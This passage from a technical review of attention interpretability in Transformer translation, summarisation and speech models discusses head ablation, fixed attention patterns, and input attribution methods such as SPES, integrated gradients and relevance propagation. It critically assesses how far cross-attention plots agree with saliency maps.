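Pruning also changes what the remaining heads do. As the encoder lost heads, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. A remaining head may thus have a function it lacked in the original model, and a pruned head may have been important there before others learned its function. Ablation without further training is the better test of what the original model relied on.

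### Fixing the attention pattern

A stronger way to test whether learned attention matters is to train a model without it. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, replaced seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer with fixed patterns, such as always attending to the previous token. The modified model scored 24.6 BLEU from English to German, compared with 25.0 for the ordinary model. The fixed patterns helped when there was little training data, raising the Vietnamese-English score from 26.2 to 29.2.

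Two of the patterns give every position the same row of weights, one favouring the start of the sentence and the other the end. Disabling either of them never changed the score by more than 0.3 points, while disabling the head that attends to the previous word lowered it by 2.3 to 5.7 points. Heads with identical rows were close to useless in this encoder, but this may not hold for cross-attention heads.

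The rest of the model also affected how important a head seemed. For German to English, disabling the one learned head lowered the score by 4.05 points with a single decoder layer but by only 0.78 with six.

You et al. also fixed cross-attention, using a diagonal that moves along the source at a constant rate set by the average ratio of source length to target length. They found a large loss on their small English-German dataset, and it also appeared in other languages and with more training data.

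| BLEU | Ordinary model | Fixed self-attention | Fixed self- and cross-attention | Fixed self-attention, one learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| English-German, large dataset | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English-French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

The loss from fixing the cross-attention pattern was greatest for Japanese, whose word order differs most from English. This makes sense because a pattern that moves steadily through the source can't follow a large change in word order.

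A model trained with one cross-attention head lost about 2 to 3 points here, whereas Michel and colleagues' model lost more than 13 when they cut its last cross-attention layer to one head after training. The two models differ in other ways, but the contrast illustrates that restricting a model during training tests what the task requires, while restricting it afterwards tests what the trained model relies on. A reading of a plot is a claim about a trained model, so the second test is the relevant one.

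### Testing heads in summarisation

Summarisation plots are harder to check because most input words have no counterpart in the output, so there is no word alignment to compare a plot with. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019) examined a Transformer trained to summarise news articles. One cross-attention head seemed to focus on places. Named entities received about 30% of its attention but made up 10% of the articles.

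Researchers removed each head in turn and measured ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words between the model's summaries and human ones. Removing a single head made no significant difference, except for a head that the designers had trained to copy words. The researchers then pruned 34 of the 64 encoder and cross-attention heads, including the one for places, with little loss. After pruning, six of the remaining heads mattered individually, which suggests that redundancy had hidden their effect.

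This weakens the claim that the place head was important for summary quality. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that the head helped the model mention places, because ROUGE-1 counts every word and a few missing place names would barely change the score. Counting place names in the summaries before and after the ablation would test that claim better. In an earlier paper, *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (2019), Baan and colleagues proposed a similar test, redirecting the head's attention from places to people to see whether people replaced places in the summary, but left it for future work.

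A second model, identical except for its random starting point, had no place head. Baan and colleagues take this as a warning against generalising from one trained model. This result doesn't make the reading wrong for the first model.

Researchers can also test cross-attention by trying to improve it. In *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao and Wang (2021) blocked selected heads of the summariser BART from attending to unimportant words. They set those words' scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the heads divided all their weight among the important words. For the analysis, they identified important words by matching the article with a human summary. They compared the result with uniform weights, representing a head that selects nothing.

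Masking helped most in the top layers, and in the topmost layer the best result came from masking 15 of the 16 heads. The gain from masking all the heads in a layer differed from the sum of the gains from masking each head alone. This is further evidence that a single head's plot doesn't fully show how the model selects content. However, the comparison exaggerates what selection adds, because uniform weights may be harmful in themselves, especially in heads that normally put most of their attention on one uninformative token.

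The practical version doesn't need a human summary because a separate model predicts the important words. Cao and Wang choose which heads to mask by trying them on other articles. On one news dataset, masking raised ROUGE-1 from 44.19 to 45.54, and human judges more often found the masked model's summaries informative. On a dataset whose summaries borrow less wording from the article, masking made almost no difference. The 2025 survey by Palikhe and colleagues lists the technique as an attention-based way to explain encoder-decoder models. The technique shows that masking these heads can change what a summary includes, but the tests on the unmodified model described above are needed to find out whether a head's ordinary weights explain an ordinary summary.

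## Comparing the plot with input attribution

Ablation tests one component at a time, whereas input attribution scores each piece of the input by its effect on the whole model's prediction. The resulting saliency map can have the same layout as an attention plot, with a row for each output token and a column for each input position, so researchers can compare the two directly.

### Hiding parts of the input

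Perturbation methods hide parts of the input and measure how much the prediction changes. For a 20-token sentence, hiding each token in turn takes only 20 extra runs. Speech is harder because the input to most speech recognisers is a spectrogram, a grid of the energy at each frequency and time. Hiding a single cell barely changes the prediction because neighbouring cells hold nearly the same information.

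Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *SPES*, hide patches of the spectrogram instead.

1. An image-segmentation algorithm groups neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches. It does this at three levels of detail, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio.
2. Each run hides about half the patches at random by setting them to zero, which is the average energy of the recording.
3. The model predicts the next token from the damaged spectrogram and the original target prefix. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, records how far the probabilities have moved across the whole vocabulary.
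4. After 20,000 runs, each cell's score is the average divergence over the runs that hid it.

If $r_i$ is the divergence in run $i$, and $M_i$ is 0 for hidden cells and 1 for visible ones, the map is

$$S=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,(1-M_i)}{\sum_i (1-M_i)}.$$

Suppose three runs hid one cell, with divergences of 2.0, 1.6 and 2.4. The cell's score is the mean, 2.0. Another cell has divergences of 0.3, 2.0 and 0.4, so its score is 0.9, but the 2.0 comes from a run that hid both cells. Such coincidences affect the scores less as the number of runs grows, which is why the method needs so many.

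SPES also hides tokens of the target prefix in 2,000 separate runs. The audio maps were most scattered for punctuation, the end-of-sentence token and the word *years*, which often follows a number. Fucci and colleagues infer that the model predicts these tokens mainly from the text it has already generated. The cross-attention weights at each of those steps would still sum to one.

### Following the gradient

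Gradient methods need only a backward pass for each output token. The simplest takes the gradient of the predicted token's score with respect to each source token's vector, and uses its length as the saliency score. "Input × gradient" multiplies the gradient by the vector itself. In Hugging Face's Marian models, both take a few lines:

```python
enc = model.model.encoder
x = (enc.embed_tokens(source_ids) * enc.embed_scale).detach().requires_grad_()
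logits = model(inputs_embeds=x, decoder_input_ids=prefix).logits[0, -1]
logits[token].backward()
saliency = x.grad[0].norm(dim=-1)        # one score per source token
signed = (x.grad * x)[0].sum(-1)         # input times gradient
```

A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can miss an input that matters a great deal. Suppose a score rises with an input until the input reaches 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although removing the input would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, often a vector of zeros, to the real input $x$:

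$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

In the example, the average gradient is 0.5 and the input is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the drop. Computing the score requires a series of backward passes and a choice of baseline.

### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine gradients with attention. For each layer they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output score $y$ with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

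$$\bar A=\mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big]$$

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient can fade a stripe without anyone having to list the tokens to mask. A head's result is $z_t=\sum_j\alpha_{t,j}v_j$, so the gradient of the score $y$ with respect to one weight is $g\cdot v_j$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to $z_t$. The product $\alpha_{t,j}\,(g\cdot v_j)$ therefore estimates how much the token's weighted value vector raises the score. An end-of-sentence token with a weight of 0.90 and $g\cdot v_j=0.01$ gets 0.009, while a word with a weight of 0.05 and $g\cdot v_j=1$ gets 0.05. Negative products are set to zero, however, so a token that lowers the score looks the same as one that has no effect.

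To combine layers, the method keeps a table $R^{ee}$ for the encoder and a table $R^{dd}$ for the decoder. Both start with each token relevant only to itself, and each self-attention layer adds $\bar A R$ to its own table. A third table, $R^{de}$, links outputs to inputs and starts at zero. Each cross-attention layer updates it by

$$R^{de}\leftarrow R^{de}+(\bar R^{dd})^\top\,\bar A\,\bar R^{ee},$$

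where the bars on $R$ mark a rescaling that gives a token and its gathered context equal weight. Decoder self-attention then passes on what other positions took from the input, by adding $\bar A R^{de}$.

Chefer and colleagues tested the encoder-decoder version on DETR, which detects objects in images. They turned each relevance map into an outline of the detected object and compared it with the outlines in a standard dataset. Average precision was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the next best method and 5.6 for the last layer's raw attention. But agreement with an object's outline measures plausibility, and a detector doesn't write a sentence token by token as a translation model does. The result is a reason to try the method on translation, where its faithfulness still needs testing.

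### Dividing relevance between source and prefix

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the predicted token's score backwards, layer by layer, without changing the total. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) adapted it to the Transformer. In this version, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

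At every decoder layer, some relevance crosses into the encoder and continues back to the source tokens. The rest ends up on the target prefix. With the total scaled to one,

$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{prefix})=1,$$

so the method, like ALTI+, shows how much the prediction depended on the source at all.

Voita and colleagues applied input attribution to English-French models, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share of the attribution fell as the translation grew and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. These models give cross-attention its own softmax, so a falling source share does not by itself indicate the dilution that affects mixed attention. The share was higher when the prefix was the model's own translation than when it was the reference. It was lower at every position when the prefix came from an unrelated sentence, even if that prefix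 was only one token long. Models trained on more data relied more on the source.

The source's end-of-sentence token received much more relevance than any other source token, which seems to contradict the near-zero value vectors in German-English models. The final punctuation mark and the last content word came next. Voita and colleagues suggest that these tokens may indicate the distance to the end of the sentence or its tone. Both results can be right because relevance propagation scores the token that enters the encoder, while a value vector comes from the encoder's output at that position. The encoder can spread information from the end token to other positions before the decoder reads them. A stripe can therefore also appear in a saliency map, where it does suggest influence.

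The shares depend on the propagation rule. Voita and colleagues left out negative contributions because including them gave heatmaps that looked unreasonable, so they chose the method partly for its plausible results. The rules are also easy to implement incorrectly. The code repository, *Analyzing Source and Target Contribution to NMT Predictions*, directs readers to the preprint because the preprint's results come from corrected code.

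### Cross-attention against saliency in speech models

The most direct comparison of cross-attention with input attribution is in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, by Papi, Fucci and colleagues. Their smallest model has 125 million parameters, transcribes English and was trained on about 3,000 hours of speech. The two larger models, with 474 and 878 million parameters, transcribe and translate English and Italian and were trained on more than 150,000 hours. The researchers tested the models on recordings from the European Parliament.

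For each output token they made two saliency maps, with 20,000 perturbations each. They made the input map by applying SPES to the spectrogram, and the other by randomly hiding the encoder's output vectors. Cross-attention uses those same vectors, so the second map removes the effect of context mixing from the comparison. Each encoder position covers about 40 milliseconds, so they shrank the input map to match by taking the highest score within each time window, across all frequencies. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the attention weights and each map, over all output tokens and positions.

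The smallest model gave these correlations:

| Decoder layer | Single heads, input map | Heads averaged, input map | Heads averaged, encoder-output map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 to 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.32 to 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| All layers averaged | – | 0.58 | 0.75 |

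In the larger models, attention averaged over all layers and heads correlated with the input map at 0.62 to 0.63 for English transcription, but only 0.49 for translation from Italian to English. The correlation with the encoder-output map was higher for every model and task, by 0.03 to 0.18. Papi and colleagues attribute this gap to context mixing. Part of it may instead come from shrinking the input map to the resolution of the attention weights, which the encoder-output map already has.

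They also ran a deletion test, which does not rely on correlation. They blanked the highest-scoring parts of the input in steps of 5% and measured the word error rate, capped at 100%, after each step. The test score is the area under the curve of error rate against the percentage of input blanked. A higher score is better here, because blanking the parts that matter should raise the error rate early. An error rate that rose in a straight line from 0 to 100% would score 50.

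| Map used to choose what to blank | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| Input saliency, one score per time position | 52.9 |
| Input saliency, full spectrogram | 91.3 |

Transcribing the test set and extracting the attention weights took about two and a half minutes for the smallest model. Computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours on the same type of graphics card, and six to eight days for the largest model.

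### Does attention explain half?

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures only about 50% of the input's relevance, and between 52% and 75% of the relevance of the encoder's output. These percentages are the correlations multiplied by 100, but a correlation is usually squared to turn it into a share. Squaring reduces the best correlation in the smallest model from 0.59 to 0.35, and reduces 0.75 to 0.57. Even the squared figures are shares of variance rather than relevance. They measure how much of the variation in one map a straight-line function of the other can reproduce.

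A head that misses half the relevance can correlate better with the saliency map than a head that covers all of it. Suppose that only two of ten positions matter, and that they matter equally. A head that puts all its weight on one of them covers half the relevance and has a correlation of 0.67 with the saliency map. A head that spreads its weight evenly over both relevant positions and two irrelevant ones covers all the relevance, but its correlation is only 0.61.

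The reference map is also an estimate, and its errors can lower the correlation. If the map correlated at 0.8 with the model's real dependence on each position, and its errors were unrelated to attention, a measured correlation of 0.59 would correspond to a true value of about 0.74. Papi and colleagues call their map a "silver reference" and defend it with deletion scores above 90 for transcription, but those scores are for the full spectrogram maps. The shrunken map they compared with attention scored 52.9. On their development data, shrinking the map with averages instead of maxima lowered the last layer's correlation from 0.58 to 0.47.

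Before the comparison, they removed the sentence's start and end tokens and standardised the attention weights at each audio position, to limit the effect of attention sinks. If they standardised across the output tokens, weights of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.88 at one position would become 0, 1.22 and −1.22, and so would weights of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.008 at another. This removes constant stripes and makes tiny fluctuations look as large as big ones. The correlation was therefore measured on a cleaned plot, and the raw heatmap that most people look at could match the saliency map better or worse.

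The deletion scores need a similar correction. Attention scores 50.1 points below the full spectrogram map, but 38.4 of those points are the difference between the full map and the time-only saliency map. Cross-attention has no frequency axis, so the fair comparison is with the time-only map, which scores 52.9 to attention's 41.2. Even this comparison favors the saliency map, because SPES finds important regions by setting them to zero and the deletion test does the same.

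The test also doesn't check individual rows. An early mistake can change every later word, so Fucci and colleagues rank the parts of the input by their importance to the whole sentence before deleting them. A method could therefore rank the regions correctly for the whole sentence but assign them to the wrong words.

Given these points, the claim of "half" doesn't hold, but several other findings do. In almost every layer, attention from single heads agreed with saliency less well than attention averaged across heads, and attention in the first two decoder layers hardly agreed with it. Attention also ranked moments in the recording less well than a saliency map of the same resolution. Late-layer attention is moderately related to what the prediction depends on, so it can suggest which regions of a recording to perturb to confirm whether they mattered.

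### Training a second model on the maps

Another way to compare maps is to give them to a new model and see whether it translates better. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, extracted maps from trained translation models and kept only the highest-scoring link in each row. They then trained a new model from scratch, multiplying its encoder self-attention scores by these maps in both training and testing. For French to English, the score rose from 28.8 BLEU without maps to 40.0 with either attention or value zeroing, but only to 30.0 with gradient saliency.

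These gains are poor evidence of faithfulness. In another experiment in the same work, Nourbakhsh and colleagues replaced the attribution maps with a table that marked which source and target words had the same part of speech. BLEU rose to 43.5 for French-English and 40.6 for Spanish-Italian, higher than with any attribution map. The table came from a grammatical tagger and contained no information about how a translation model works. The comparison is uneven because the table could link a word to several others, but it shows that a map can raise BLEU a great deal without explaining any model.

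The maps also depend on the complete target sentence, so they can reveal part of it. They link source words to target words, whereas encoder self-attention links source words to each other. The new model was therefore probably using the maps as encoded information about the target sentence rather than as a guide to where the encoder should attend.

The larger 2026 study by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, which the section on contributions introduced, tried the same thing in cross-attention, where source-target maps would seem to belong. The results with attention maps from Marian-MT were much worse there:

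| BLEU, translation into English | No map | Encoder scores multiplied by map | Cross-attention scores multiplied by map | Cross-attention scores replaced by map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25.8 | 45.8 | 25.6 | 15.7 |
| French | 27.0 | 55.8 | 19.9 | 16.6 |
| Arabic | 40.7 | 66.4 | 26.3 | 13.7 |

Few combinations helped cross-attention. The best was integrated gradients with multiplication, which added 4.7 points for French.

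Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch during decoding. The map has a fixed row for each word of the reference, but the model generates its own translation. Once it adds or skips a word, every later row is applied at the wrong step. This affects the encoder less because it processes the whole map before decoding starts.

Part of the damage from replacement may come from how they inserted the maps. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and used it in place of the scores before the softmax. The highest-scoring source token then gets at most $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight of the lowest-scoring one. With 30 source tokens, one scoring 1 and the rest 0, the top token gets a weight of only 0.09. Replacement therefore gives every head the same nearly flat pattern, however accurate the map is.

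The Arabic results suggest a further problem. When the maps replaced the cross-attention scores, six of the eight attribution methods gave between 13.7 and 14.5 BLEU, while gradient saliency and value zeroing gave about 40. Input × gradient is closely related to saliency and performed almost identically to it in the encoder, so the quality of the maps probably does not explain a gap of more than 25 points between them.

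One experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured how well the second model reproduced the first model's own translations instead of human references. Attention maps in the encoder raised the German-English score from 54.6 to 75.4 BLEU. In the tests with human references, random maps lowered the scores by two to three points, so the attribution maps must contain real information. But that information could be about the words of the finished translation rather than the computation that produced them. Comparing attribution maps with equally detailed word links from a separate aligner would help distinguish these possibilities.

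The poor results in cross-attention show only that a second model couldn't use a fixed, rescaled copy of the original cross-attention weights while generating its own sentence, so the original weights may still have been faithful.

### When attribution is worth its cost

For text, attribution is rarely too slow to use. Deleting each token of a short sentence takes a few dozen runs, which fit in one batch, and a gradient takes a single backward pass. Attribution for speech is slow mainly because a spectrogram has so many parts to hide. Even so, 27 hours for the 1,130 English test segments is about a minute and a half per segment, which is practical for a few important cases.

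Attribution is most useful in these situations:

- **The question involves the target prefix.** Relevance propagation divides the prediction between source and prefix, and hiding tokens on each side gives a check that doesn't depend on propagation rules.
- **Someone will act on the explanation.** A medical transcript with a doubtful word justifies thousands of runs on that word.
- **The plot has a strong stripe.** A gradient-weighted map or a few deletions can show whether the token under it affects the prediction.
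- **A cheap method needs calibration.** Running perturbation on a random sample of sentences shows how often attention picks the same regions, before anyone relies on attention for the rest.

Input attribution adds less when the answer can be checked directly. For example, averaged late-layer attention gives word timestamps for a recording quickly, and these can be checked against known word times. Attribution also can't replace ablation for a claim about a particular head, because it measures an input's effect through the whole model.

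For any method, the caption should state which score the method explains. SPES explains changes to the whole probability distribution, and those changes may come from words other than the one the model wrote. To learn why a model wrote *everything* instead of *nothing*, it is better to attribute the difference between the two words' scores.

Perturbation also requires choosing whether to let the model recompute its attention weights after tokens are removed or to hold the original ones fixed. Huang and Chan (2026) draw this distinction in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Only holding the weights fixed, as value zeroing does within a layer, tests the attention pattern in the plot. They also found that some removal tests favour methods with higher average scores, because those scores determine how many words stay in the input.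 A fair comparison between an attention plot and a saliency map removes the same amount of input for both.
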